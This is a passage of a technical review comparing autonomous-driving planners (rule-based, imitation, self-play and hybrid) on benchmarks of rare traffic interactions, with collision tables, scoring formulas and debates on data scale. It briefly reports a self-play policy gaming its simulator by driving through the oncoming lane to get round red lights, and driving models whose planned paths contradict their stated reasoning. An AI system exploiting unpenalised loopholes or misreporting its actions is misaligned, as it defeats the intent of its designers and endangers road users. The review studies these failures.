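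The SMART result is also weak evidence about imitation in general, because its designers built the model to predict and simulate traffic, and Distelzweig's team used a small version with one million parameters. A larger model designed for planning might do considerably better.

The simulator leaves out traffic lights and stop signs, which matter a great deal at the junctions where many of these interactions happen. It also gives planners the positions of nearby road users even when something would block a real car's view. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements, and any contact with them counts as the ego vehicle's fault.

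### Collisions with unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues then changed how the vehicles around the ego vehicle were controlled. Besides the car-following formula, they used SMART, log replay, copies of the self-play planner, and a second self-play policy that they could set to be aggressive or cautious. The table gives the share of interactive scenarios in which each planner caused a collision.

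| Surrounding traffic | PDM | SMART | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner | 0.9% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Aggressive drivers | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Car-following formula | 1.7% | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| SMART | 1.0% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Cautious drivers | 1.0% | 15.3% | 5.9% |
| Log replay | 3.1% | 8.7% | 21.2% |

The self-play planner rarely hit copies of itself, but it caused eight times as many collisions in rule-based traffic and more than 40 times as many in replayed traffic. Distelzweig's team concludes that it overfitted to its training opponents, learning behavior that works only with drivers like itself.

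More training did not steadily reduce the planner's collisions with rule-based traffic. In tests of versions saved at intervals during training, these collisions remained about ten times as common as collisions with the planner's own copies, which stayed close to zero throughout. The gap was even larger for a second planner, which had a more detailed reward that included comfort and lane-keeping.

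The log-replay figure probably overstates the danger, because replayed drivers do not yield. Under the rules for assigning blame, the ego vehicle is excused when another car hits it from behind, but not when it hits a car whose driver would have yielded in real traffic.

SMART's traffic is a better guide because it reacts and drives more like people do. On Waymo's realism scale for simulated traffic, SMART scored 0.74 in these scenarios, compared with 0.67 for the car-following formula and 0.80 for the recorded traffic. The self-play planner caused collisions in 4.6% of scenarios with SMART's traffic, far below 21.2% but still nine times its rate with copies of itself.

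It also hit cautious drivers much more often than aggressive ones. This may be because it drives as if other cars will clear a junction promptly, so it arrives while a hesitant driver is still there. The aggressive drivers may have been more like those it trained with.

SMART had the same problem, even though it learns by imitation. It caused collisions in 4.3% of scenarios with its own kind of traffic and 15.3% with cautious drivers. PDM's collision rate stayed low in every setting, but it often failed to move, which gave it fewer chances to hit anyone.

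How the other vehicles are simulated can also nearly eliminate a planner's lead. The self-play planner scored 19 points more than SMART in the interactive scenarios when a car-following formula controlled the other vehicles, but only 1.16 points more (38.81 to 37.65) with log replay.

### Combining rules with self-play

Because PDM was safe but often stuck, and the self-play planner was assertive but rough, Distelzweig's team combined them. At each moment the hybrid does the following:

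1. It generates and scores PDM's 15 options.
2. If at least one scores above zero, it carries out the best of them.
3. If every option would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, it takes the self-play planner's eight most likely actions.
4. It projects each action one second ahead, assuming that other road users keep their present velocity, and carries out the one with the highest score.

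In rule-based traffic, this raised the interactive score from the self-play planner's 46.69 to 48.49 and cut collisions from 4.0% of scenarios to 0.5%. It also reached fewer goals (66.7% against 80.2%), so the higher score came from smoother driving when it succeeded. In traffic that mixed aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, the score rose more, from 51.46 to 56.71.

The hybrid had the highest score in 15 of the 16 combinations of eight kinds of traffic and two sets of scenarios. The exception was interactive driving among copies of the self-play planner, where the self-play planner scored 59.53 and the hybrid scored 59.37. In replayed traffic, the hybrid still caused collisions in 14.6% of scenarios, so PDM's caution did not fully compensate for the self-play planner's expectations of others.

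Part of the hybrid's improvement in score comes from its fourth step, which ranks actions with the same formula that BehaviorBench uses to grade planners. That formula includes comfort, alignment and centring, which the self-play planner had no reward for and no chance to check its actions against. Giving the self-play planner the same final check without PDM would separate the benefit of the check from the benefit of PDM's rules. The formula can't explain all of the fall in collisions, since both planners were already built to avoid them.

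### Val14 and interPlan

The same planners were also tested on two sets of scenarios in the nuPlan simulator. One, Val14, is a widely used set of 1,118 mostly ordinary scenarios. Distelzweig's team found that lane-following with a collision check was enough to do well on it, so it is a poor test of interaction.

interPlan is harder. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced it as a set of modified nuPlan scenes, in which the ego vehicle meets jaywalking pedestrians, accident sites, roadworks, or obstacles that it has to overtake. Others require a lane change in light or heavy traffic. There are 80 scenarios in eight categories. They have no recorded human solution, so a planner cannot learn from them by imitation and has to rely on what it learned from ordinary nuPlan driving.

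| Planner | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|
| PDM (rules) | 92.13 | 41.68 |
| DiffusionPlanner (imitation) | 82.80 | 25.76 |
| Self-play | 67.24 | 42.10 |
| PDM and self-play hybrid | 92.49 | 43.24 |

These are nuPlan scores, which combine safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, so they are not comparable with BehaviorBench's. This time the imitation planner, DiffusionPlanner, lost the largest share of its score, at 69%. PDM lost 55% and the self-play planner 37%.

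With only 80 scenarios, one complete success adds 1.25 points to the average. The self-play planner's lead of 0.42 points over PDM and the hybrid's lead of 1.14 over the self-play planner are therefore too small to matter. DiffusionPlanner's deficit of about 16 points is much more convincing.

PDM and the self-play planner again had similar total scores but drove differently. PDM often stayed behind the obstacle, scoring 44.91 for progress along the route and 100 for driving in the correct direction. The self-play planner got further, partly by using oncoming lanes, and scored 69.62 for progress and 61.25 for direction.

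The hybrid gained little in either nuPlan test. The nuPlan simulator was too slow for the hybrid to project its eight actions ahead, so it used the self-play planner's most likely action. This fits the suspicion that the final check accounts for much of the hybrid's gain in BehaviorBench, where even a tenth of a second of projection raised the score sharply.

A very hard test can also fail to separate planners, because they all get stuck in the same scenes. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) introduced InterPlan-LongTail, a variant with another 80 scenarios built using interPlan's tools. These scenarios are meant to be dangerous but still allow a planner to recover.

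### The Rater Feedback Score

Closed-loop tests like these start from tracked positions, but many newer planners work from camera images, which are harder to simulate. Xu and colleagues therefore use an open-loop test for the 11 categories of rare scenario in WOD-E2E. They compare the planner's path for the next five seconds with three paths that people have graded.

The graders find the moment when the ego vehicle has to make a decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths from that moment, and software reduces them to a varied selection of usually fewer than 12. The graders then choose three, including at least one that shows good driving. Each of the three starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, with further deductions for a combination of faults.

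A planner receives the full grade of a path if it stays close enough to it, and less if it strays:

score = path's grade × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0)

Here *d* is the larger of two ratios, the planner's lengthwise error divided by the allowed lengthwise error and its sideways error divided by the allowed sideways error. The allowed errors are 4 m lengthwise and 1 m sideways at 3 seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m at 5 seconds. They shrink at lower speeds and are half as large for a path that starts below 1.4 m/s. At each time, the planner's score is the highest it gets from any of the three paths. The Rater Feedback Score is the average of these two scores, with a minimum of 4.

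Suppose that in the left turn the ego vehicle is almost stationary, and the graders give 10 points to waiting and no more than 4 to either of the other two paths. The planner creeps forward and is 2.4 m ahead of the waiting path's position at 3 seconds and 3 m ahead at 5 seconds. The allowances at those times are 2 m and 3.6 m. At 3 seconds *d* is 2.4 / 2, or 1.2, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. At 5 seconds the planner is within the allowance and scores the full 10. The final score is the average of the two, about 8.2.

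Scores can't fall below 4, so they don't show how bad the worst paths are. In one example from Xu's team, all three graded paths turn left, and the planner turns right but still gets 4 points. A planner that drove perfectly in two-thirds of scenarios and failed completely in the rest would average 8, the same as one that drove fairly well in all of them.

The allowances are also wide for close encounters. A car moving at 11 m/s covers the full allowance of 7.2 m in about two-thirds of a second. In the earlier version of the left turn, the ego vehicle and the pedestrian missed each other by 0.7 seconds, so two paths that differ by the full allowance could have very different consequences.

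Still, the Rater Feedback Score corrects a fault in the usual measure, the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one. Several paths may be reasonable, but this measure penalises any that differ from the recorded one. Xu and colleagues plotted both measures for 19 entries on their public leaderboard and found only a loose relationship. An entry called WayNet had one of the lowest average errors, 2.8 m, but a much lower Rater Feedback Score than most. HMVLM, a planner based on a vision-language model, had a larger distance error than many entries but ranked near the top.

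### The WOD-E2E leaderboard

Xu's team discussed six planners with published reports. Their Rater Feedback Scores ranged from 7.543 for Swin-Trajectory, a small network that uses three front cameras, to 7.986 for Poutine, which is based on a vision-language model. Poutine's developers also used this score as a training reward, which may partly explain its lead.

Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open. In May, *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) reported a score of 7.74 for a newer model, which is below Poutine's 2025 result, and an average distance error of 2.81 m over five seconds. Scores cannot fall below 4 and most published ones are between 7.5 and 8, so small differences in rank mean little.

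Waymo ranks entries by their average score across the 11 categories, so debris and roadworks count as much as junctions and cut-ins, regardless of how many scenarios each category has.

### Newer tests of long-tail driving

KITScenes LongTail, the dataset from *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, also accepts more than one reasonable path. Its 1,000 scenarios emphasize roadworks, accidents, bad weather, night driving and fast overtaking. A planned path scores up to 10 if it resembles the expert's, 7 if only the speed is wrong, and 4 if it ignores the driving instruction. Leaving the road without a crash scores 1, and a crash scores 0. Uncomfortable driving lowers the score by up to two points in the first three cases.

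None of the models tested had trained on this dataset. Alpamayo 2, a driving model that writes out its reasoning, had the highest average score, 5.06. UniAD, an older end-to-end planner, scored 3.29, and the general-purpose models GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.05 and 4.18. Most averages were near the level for a path that does not follow its instruction. However, the scoring is strict, and even the expert's own driving scored only 5.93 when the researchers reduced it to simple steering and speed commands and played those back.

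The models' planned paths often didn't match their stated actions. Depending on the model, at least one stated action was missing from the planned path in 50% to 97% of scenarios. Eight of the ten models would have scored higher if a simple program had carried out their stated actions. The two exceptions were Alpamayo 2 and its predecessor, which had the best planned paths.

This is also an open-loop test. In a separate comparison on simulated drives, its score correlated with a closed-loop score at 0.59, somewhat more strongly than distance error did (−0.45). The researchers also chose scenarios in which the ego vehicle has to react to its surroundings, rather than ones in which others react to it, so the results are more relevant to a closed lane than to a negotiated merge.

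*nuReasoning* also tests planners on its long-tail clips. The score has a similar structure to BehaviorBench's:

score = *C* × *R* × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the human driver)

*C* and *R* again cover collisions and staying on the road. Other agents replay their recorded motion.

| Planner | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Other datasets | 50.45 |
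| nuVLA | Ordinary driving from NAVSIM | 52.63 |
| UniAD | nuReasoning | 55.65 |
| DiffusionDrive | nuReasoning | 57.86 |
| AutoVLA | nuReasoning | 59.05 |
| nuVLA | nuReasoning | 64.98 |
| nuVLA | nuReasoning, with written explanations | 73.09 |

nuVLA is the paper's own planner, and its three rows are the most informative. The version that learned from ordinary driving scored 12 points less than the one that learned from long-tail clips. Some of that gap may come from differences in cameras and procedure between the two datasets. The loss also occurred in the other direction, since the best nuVLA version scored 72.73 on NAVSIM, where the planner trained on NAVSIM scored 81.95.

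Even the best planner lost most of its points for driving differently from the human, scoring 96.25 for avoiding collisions and 62.18 for similarity. In the left turn, a planner that waits where the recorded driver went first would lose points under this formula, although waiting might be just as good.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used closed-loop tests in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. They added people and vehicles to more than 230 real nuPlan scenes and had a vision-language model direct them according to written instructions. In one type of scene, pedestrians run across the road to catch a bus. In another, fallen bicycles block the pavement and force people into the traffic lane.

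| Planner | Progress | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with a learned component) | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.651 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 0.855 | 0.767 | 0.644 |
| PLUTO (imitation) | 0.924 | 0.664 | 0.616 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 0.818 | 0.507 | 0.409 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 0.861 | 0.459 | 0.380 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 0.935 | 0.425 | 0.373 |

PDM-Closed was close to the top here, although it did badly in BehaviorBench's interactive scenarios. The two results are compatible because a cautious planner that cannot change lanes is well suited to stopping in lane for a running pedestrian, but not to reaching a goal on the far side of a busy junction. Diffusion Planner made the most progress and had one of the lowest safety scores. The simple car-following formula did much worse than PLUTO, so using rules was not enough to make a planner safe.

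To save time, Gu's team generated the pedestrians' movements in advance and replayed them for every planner, so the pedestrians did not react to the ego vehicle. They also averaged 2.04 m/s, about twice the speed of pedestrians in the nuPlan logs. Some of the difference comes from pedestrians running for a bus, but the scenes may be harder than their real equivalents.

In a second set of tests, the people and vehicles reacted in real time. These scenarios require understanding a situation, for example to obey a police officer or to know when to sound the horn. Gu and colleagues added a language model to the car-following formula to make such decisions, which raised the overall score from 0.353 to 0.389. When they also let the language model order a stop, penalties in the scenarios without a horn fell from 0.561 to 0.146. But progress in those scenarios fell from 0.600 to 0.395, and the overall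 score dropped to 0.309, below the 0.353 achieved without a language model.

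## Why learned planners fail in rare interactions, and which training changes help

Learned planners do badly in rare interactions partly because their training data contains so few of them, but more data would not remove every cause. A planner that only copies human driving is never trained on the results of its own mistakes, and the driver may have known things the log doesn't record. Many planners also depend on forecasts that treat each road user separately. Researchers have tested these explanations by changing how planners are trained and measuring the effect.

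### The curse of rarity

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect performance on each example, then adjusts the parameters based on the average. This average estimates the gradient, the direction of fastest improvement. Liu and Feng describe a "curse of rarity": they argue that when informative examples are rare, the estimate is unreliable because random variation from all the other examples can obscure them.

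Suppose one scenario in a million is critical to safety, and every critical scenario pushes a certain parameter up by one unit. Each routine scenario pushes it up or down by one unit with equal probability. A trillion scenarios would contain about a million critical ones, which together would push the parameter up by about a million units. The routine pushes would not cancel exactly, and their sum would typically be about a million units in one direction or the other, so the signal would be no larger than the noise. If the program could set every routine push to zero, it would reach the same signal-to-noise ratio with only a million scenarios.

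Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. If *p* is the share of critical scenarios, then

variance using all scenarios ≥ variance using only critical scenarios ÷ *p*

where the variance measures how much the estimate fluctuates from batch to batch. The proof assumes that routine scenarios contribute nothing on average, and that a single routine example is as noisy as a critical one. Liu and Feng expect equal noise mainly at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. Once a network handles routine driving well, routine examples may push its parameters much less, which would weaken the curse.

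One remedy is to train the planner on critical scenarios. Liu and Feng warn that these must include near-misses, in which the car avoided a crash, as well as crashes, so that the planner can compare success with failure. A crash recording may also begin with a long stretch that contains nothing useful for learning about safety.

### Training on harder scenarios

Bronstein and colleagues tried this remedy on 14,000 hours of Waymo driving, using the ten groups from their difficulty model. They trained the same planner on different selections of the data and had each version drive in 20,000 randomly chosen scenarios. The table gives averages over ten training runs for each selection. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road or the route, and progress is the distance covered relative to the recorded driver's.

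| Training scenarios | Collisions | Any failure | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Mostly hard | 1.17% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Gradual shift toward hard | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Training on a random tenth of the data instead of all of it made no measurable difference. Training on only the easiest tenth nearly tripled collisions, while favouring hard scenarios cut them by 14% to 20%. The "mostly hard" selection drew about 57% of its examples from the hardest group and 2% from the easiest. The gradual selection began with equal shares from each group and ended with roughly 35% from the hardest and 1% from the easiest.

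The planner trained only on the hardest tenth collided much less often than the random-tenth planner in the most difficult test scenarios. In easy ones it did the same or worse, particularly at staying on the road and following its route. So a planner does learn something from routine driving, contrary to the simplifying assumption in Liu and Feng's proof. The planner trained with the gradual shift improved less in the hardest scenarios but had the lowest overall failure rate.

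A cut of 14% to 20% is useful but far smaller than the theory might suggest. Bronstein's team did not report results for rare interactions separately, and the hardest tenth of all driving includes far more than one-in-a-million scenarios. But the hardest group contains far more crowded scenes than the easiest, so some of the improvement probably came from encounters with other road users.

### Learning from consequences

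Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains a planner to assign high probability to what the recorded driver did next. The planner learns only from positions that the driver reached, so it is not trained to recover from its own errors.

Suppose a planner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, and after its first mistake it makes one at every later step because its surroundings are unfamiliar. Over 100 steps, or 10 seconds at ten steps a second, it will make about 5 mistakes on average. Over 200 steps it will make about 19, nearly four times as many. A planner that recovered after every mistake would average 0.1 and 0.2 mistakes. In the worst case, the total error of behaviour cloning therefore grows with the square of the driving time.

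Closed-loop imitation reduces this problem. The planner drives in simulation while a second network is trained to distinguish its driving from recorded human driving, and the planner learns to make the two indistinguishable. The planner's worst-case error then grows only in proportion to driving time. But this training does not treat a collision as worse than any other departure from human behaviour, so a planner that scrapes a parked car but otherwise drives normally may still look quite human to the second network.

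Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added explicit penalties. Their method, BC-SAC, combines behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning and maximises

expected total reward + *λ* × log-probability of the recorded driver's actions

where *λ* sets how much weight copying gets. The reward is zero as long as the ego vehicle stays at least 1 m from the nearest vehicle and from the road's edge. Passing another vehicle with 0.4 m to spare costs 0.6 points at that moment, and touching it costs 1. Being at the road's edge costs 1 point, and being a metre beyond it costs 2. The reward says nothing about traffic rules or getting anywhere, so the planner has to pick those up by copying.

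Lu's team trained planners on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and used the same difficulty model to choose scenarios. All the planners in the table learned from the hardest tenth of the scenarios. A failure here means a collision or leaving the road.

| Planner | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Progress, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
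| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

In the hardest 1% of scenarios, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation. Over all scenarios it failed slightly more often, but the difference was within the margin of error. It also drove shorter distances, which gives a planner fewer chances to collide. In a separate experiment, adding a small reward for progress made the planner drive significantly further with little loss of safety.

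BC-SAC failed in 1.76% of the harder half of scenarios and 2.81% of all scenarios. If the two test sets were comparable, it failed in about 3.9% of the easier half, a higher rate than in the hardest 1%. This estimate is uncertain because the sets came from different recordings. But the same pattern appeared when BC-SAC trained on all the data, which suggests that the penalties help less in ordinary driving than in emergencies.

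Lu and colleagues also looked at 40 failures by each of two planners. Closed-loop imitation clipped something at its side in 16 cases and BC-SAC in 8, which is consistent with penalties training a planner to avoid small contacts. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures, a replayed road user hit the ego vehicle after it left the recorded path, compared with 6 for closed-loop imitation. Real drivers might have avoided some of those crashes, so log replay may understate BC-SAC's advantage. But BC-SAC caused seven collisions by entering another lane badly, and closed-loop imitation caused none this way. Because the other road users in the simulation could not react to the ego vehicle, the experiment is better evidence about avoiding collisions than about negotiating who goes first.

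### What the recorded driver knew

Copying human drivers can also fail when the planner has different information from them, a problem called the imitation gap. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with fog. A planner that learns from drives in clear weather copies the speed of drivers who could see far ahead. It should slow down in fog, but none of its recordings show anyone doing so. A smaller gap exists in any weather, since a human driver may hear a horn that a car without microphones can't detect.

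The same thing could happen in the left turn. One driver waits because a pedestrian on the kerb looks ready to step out, and another goes because a pedestrian in the same spot is looking at a phone. If the log records each pedestrian only as a box on the kerb, the planner is trained on two different responses to the same input and can't learn which one fits.

To measure the effect, Grislain's team trained planners on 152,808 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in which the ego vehicle's path crossed another road user's. Some planners received everything in the log, while others received only what was within a few metres or had most vehicles removed from their input at random. The team trained each kind once by imitation alone and once with small added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

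| What the planner could see | Collisions, copying only | Collisions, with penalties | Off-road, copying only | Off-road, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the log | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| 6 m around the car | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| 4 m around the car | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| Each vehicle hidden 70% of the time | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

Grislain and colleagues conclude that penalties help close the gap. They noticed that the planners with penalties braked hard when something came into view. The recorded drivers had rarely needed to brake hard, because they had seen it coming.

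The collision figures support this explanation only weakly. A planner that could see just 4 m collided in 24.3% of scenarios, barely more than the 22.2% for one that could see everything. If penalties worked mainly by closing the imitation gap, they should help most when the view is most restricted. They did for leaving the road, where they cut the rate by 40% with a 4 m view, but they hardly changed the same planner's collision rate. Because the planner with full information collided almost as often, something other than the imitation gap must have caused most of the collisions.

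### Forecasts that cannot all come true

In the left turn, the ego vehicle and the oncoming car can each go or wait. Suppose a model forecasts them separately and gives each a 50% chance of going. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both go and collide, and a 25% chance that both wait. In real traffic, one nearly always goes while the other waits. A planner that uses separate forecasts may therefore brake for very unlikely collisions, or fail to account for how its own move will change what the other driver does.

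Waymo's *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera et al., 2023) predicts road users' joint movements step by step, a method Baniodeh's team later adopted. Every half second, it picks one of 169 possible moves for each road user, so road users can respond to each other's moves only at the next step. This delay is reasonable because drivers generally need at least half a second to react to a vehicle braking ahead.

The researchers compared this joint version with one that forecast the two road users separately, on pairs that Waymo had selected for their interactions. The forecasts overlapped, meaning that the two road users would have collided, at a rate of 4.0% when made separately and 2.9% when made jointly. In one example, the separate forecasts had a turning vehicle drive through a pedestrian, while the joint forecasts kept the two apart.

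Joint prediction can still mislead a planner about how other road users will respond. Suppose the ego vehicle is stopped behind another car, and the planner is evaluating a plan to move forward. In recorded traffic, the car behind usually moves because the car in front has already gone. A model that has learned only this correlation will predict that the front car drives off when the ego vehicle moves, so a plan that would cause a rear-end collision looks safe.

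MotionLM avoids this error by letting each road user respond only to what others have already done. When Seff and colleagues removed that restriction and gave the model one road user's whole future path, the main accuracy score for forecasts of the other was 8.2% higher than when each was forecast separately. With the restriction in place, the gain was 3.7%. A developer choosing between the two versions by accuracy would pick the one that can mistake a cause for an effect.

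MotionLM forecast two road users at a time, so it could not represent the turning car, the oncoming car and the pedestrian in the left turn together. Waymo's later models forecast eight. Seff's team tested MotionLM's forecasts on interactions in general. They did not test driving or single out rare interactions, so their results do not show how many collisions joint prediction would prevent.

### The dispute over scale

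Bronstein's team found that ten times as much data made no difference. Three years later, a larger Waymo study found that scale did help. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 prediction models, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, and found that the error fell with the amount of computation used in training:

error = *a* × computation^(−*b*) + constant

The best results came from enlarging the model and the dataset together. For ten times the computation, the estimated best combination is a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. This is compatible with the finding from Bronstein's team, who kept the planner and the number of training steps the same, which limited how much the extra data could help.

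Baniodeh's team then turned the prediction models into planners and tested them in closed loop, with a mixture of replayed and reactive traffic. Failures also fell as computation increased, again toward a constant. A scenario counted as a failure if the planner collided or travelled much further or less far than the human driver. A cautious planner could therefore fail without any danger, and the published trend does not show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions. The team chose the test scenarios for interest and variety but did not break down the results by rarity or type of interaction.

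The case for scale depends on the assumption that a model that improves on average will also improve in difficult situations. Enough data is easier to get because models also learned useful driving from the other vehicles in Waymo's logs. Ten miles of this observed driving were as useful as two or three miles of the ego vehicle's own. The other vehicles may also get into situations that Waymo's trained drivers avoid.

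Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye accept that scale helps but argue that it is much too slow for rare, dangerous errors. They start from a relationship found in many areas of machine learning:

error ≈ parameters^(−*α*) + examples^(−*α*)

with *α* usually below 0.1. Suppose a safe car needs its error to fall from one in a hundred to one in a million, a factor of 10,000. With *α* = 0.1, this takes 10,000^(1/0.1), or 10^40, times as many parameters and examples.

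They attribute the small exponent to the long tail of driving situations. If the *i*-th most common kind of situation has a frequency proportional to *i*^(−*β*), their analysis gives *α* = (*β* − 1) ÷ 2*β*, which is 0.1 when *β* is 1.25. Their reasoning resembles the curse of rarity, but they add that even the informative examples are noisy, because there are often several good ways to drive through a situation and the log records only one.

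The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact exponent. If *β* were 2, *α* would be 0.25 and the required increase would still be 10^16. The assumption that training error measures danger is weaker. A model that gives equal probability to two safe paths will have a sizeable error whichever one the driver took. Baniodeh's team also suggests that some of the constant in its formula may be uncertainty that no model could remove. A planner might therefore become much safer without its training error falling anywhere near one in a million.

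The calculation also assumes that the mix of training examples stays the same. Mobileye recommends changing that mix by using its Meteor tool to find recurring failures and then training on them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua report no driving results that compare this approach with putting the same effort into scale. Baniodeh's team acknowledges that straight driving dominates its data and asks whether a model could learn more from fewer examples if the scenarios were harder. It also cites Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found large gains from increasing the share of long-tail scenarios.

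So the two companies disagree more about how far general scaling can go without data selection than about whether to select data. To settle that, researchers would need to measure how failures in particular kinds of rare interaction change as models grow, and neither company has reported such measurements.

### Self-play with GigaFlow

Self-play avoids the shortage of rare interactions by creating traffic in which conflicts happen constantly. The planner learns from its own observations and the consequences of its actions, rather than from a human driver whose actions it could misinterpret. However, nothing in self-play makes the other drivers behave like people.

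The largest well-known example is GigaFlow, a simulator from researchers at Apple. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used it to train a driving policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic and no human data (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). GigaFlow simulates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, so ten days of training amount to about 10,000 years. The policy set records on three benchmarks and beat earlier planners in recorded scenarios with human traffic.

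It also averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents in simulation. The other vehicles in that test had learned to drive through the same self-play, so the figure can't be compared with human crash rates, especially since the self-play planner in BehaviorBench became far more dangerous among unfamiliar drivers.

GigaFlow guards against that problem by giving simulated drivers different reward weights, so that some put avoiding collisions above almost everything else while others give more weight to making progress. Distelzweig and colleagues consider this highly effective at producing a policy that copes with varied traffic. But *TerraZero* (2026) points out that GigaFlow used only synthetic maps, and *SHRED* (2026) points out that GigaFlow's pedestrians and cyclists move by the same rules as its cars. Those rules are for steered vehicles, so a pedestrian in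 the left turn could not jump back onto the kerb. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the broader concern that self-play policies may behave in ways people cannot predict and may fail to coordinate with them.

An attempt to build a system like GigaFlow shows which skills self-play teaches most easily. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each was about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's policy, and they trained for 57 and 630 simulated years, far less than GigaFlow's did. On the main test routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, they scored 29 and 30 out of 100, while GigaFlow scored 93.

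Most of the shortfall came from breaking traffic rules and making wrong turns. Of the two policies, the one better at avoiding collisions hit other vehicles about as rarely as GigaFlow. It had 15 such collisions across three sets of routes, and in at least four, another vehicle ran into it. The policy had no reward for stopping at stop signs, and it generally stopped only when another vehicle was coming. In 14% of the 117 violations the researchers watched, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. It also learned to get around some red lights by driving through the oncoming lane, where the simulator did not penalise it.

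One of the failures came from the interaction between vehicles. When the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, both cars sometimes braked in time but then stayed stopped because neither would yield. Sisask and colleagues counted this as a blocked route, so a collision rate would not include it.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extended self-play to planners that drive from camera images. Their performance kept improving with more training, while the performance of BehaviorBench's self-play planner in unfamiliar traffic did not. GigaFlow's record benchmark scores are averages over many kinds of driving, so they are only indirect evidence that it handles rare interactions with people well.

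### Generated camera views and Alpamayo

Dashcams record many rare events, but usually with a single forward-facing camera, and planners that drive from images often need several views. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates matching side and rear views. It first estimates how the camera moved, then uses a video-generating model to produce the new views. The road users' behaviour still comes from the original recording, so the method makes real rare events usable for these planners but does not create new events.

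Liu's team tested the generated views by using them to train Nvidia's Alpamayo R1, a forerunner of the Alpamayo 2 reasoning model. The model then drove through 53 long-tail events in a closed-loop simulator with realistic images. The table shows the average score (higher is better) and the results for complex intersections, the category closest to dense interaction.

| Extra training data | Score | Collisions | Score, intersections | Collisions, intersections |
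|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% | 0.457 | 71.4% |
| 10,000 random examples | 0.716 | 11.1% | 0.659 | 25.0% |
| The same, plus rare events with real views | 0.764 | 0% | 0.743 | 0% |
| The same, plus rare events with generated views | 0.748 | 0% | 0.747 | 0% |
| Generated views of Nvidia's and Waymo's rare events, plus the random examples | 0.748 | 5.6% | 0.699 | 12.5% |

Generated views worked almost as well as real ones. Liu and colleagues emphasise the rise in average score from 0.534 to 0.748, but about 85% of it came from the random examples, before the model saw any generated data. Those examples may mainly have helped the model adjust to the cameras and the simulator. The generated views added 0.032 to the average score and 0.088 to the score at complex intersections.

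Adding rare events from Waymo's long-tail dataset improved scores for cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks, but lowered them for complex intersections. Liu's team says this is because Waymo's data has too few junctions where people or traffic cones direct traffic, which were common in Nvidia's data. Adding more long-tail data can therefore hurt performance if it covers different kinds of rare events.

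These differences depend on very few events. The collision rates appear to be calculated from about 18 events rather than 53, since 5.6% is one in 18 and 11.1% is two in 18. If so, the drop from 11.1% to zero is a difference of two collisions, and a planner with no collisions in 18 events could still have a true collision rate of up to about 15%. The intersection results seem to come from about eight events.

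The experiment compares training data, so it doesn't show whether written reasoning helps. Without extra training, Alpamayo R1 and the later Alpamayo 1.5 both collided in more than half of the events, and 1.5 collided in 75% of those at complex intersections. The *nuReasoning* tests provide better evidence about written reasoning, because training with written explanations raised the same planner's score by eight points. However, that score rewards similarity to the human driver, and the other road users could not react, so the gain may come more from choosing the recorded response than from handling people who react to the planner.

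## What the records of driverless fleets show

In simulation, most planners do worse when several road users compete for the same space. Driverless taxis meet such situations on public roads every day, so researchers can use their crash reports to check whether the same weakness hurts people. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). For other operators, researchers can count crashes but cannot calculate crashes per mile.

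### Waymo's crash rates

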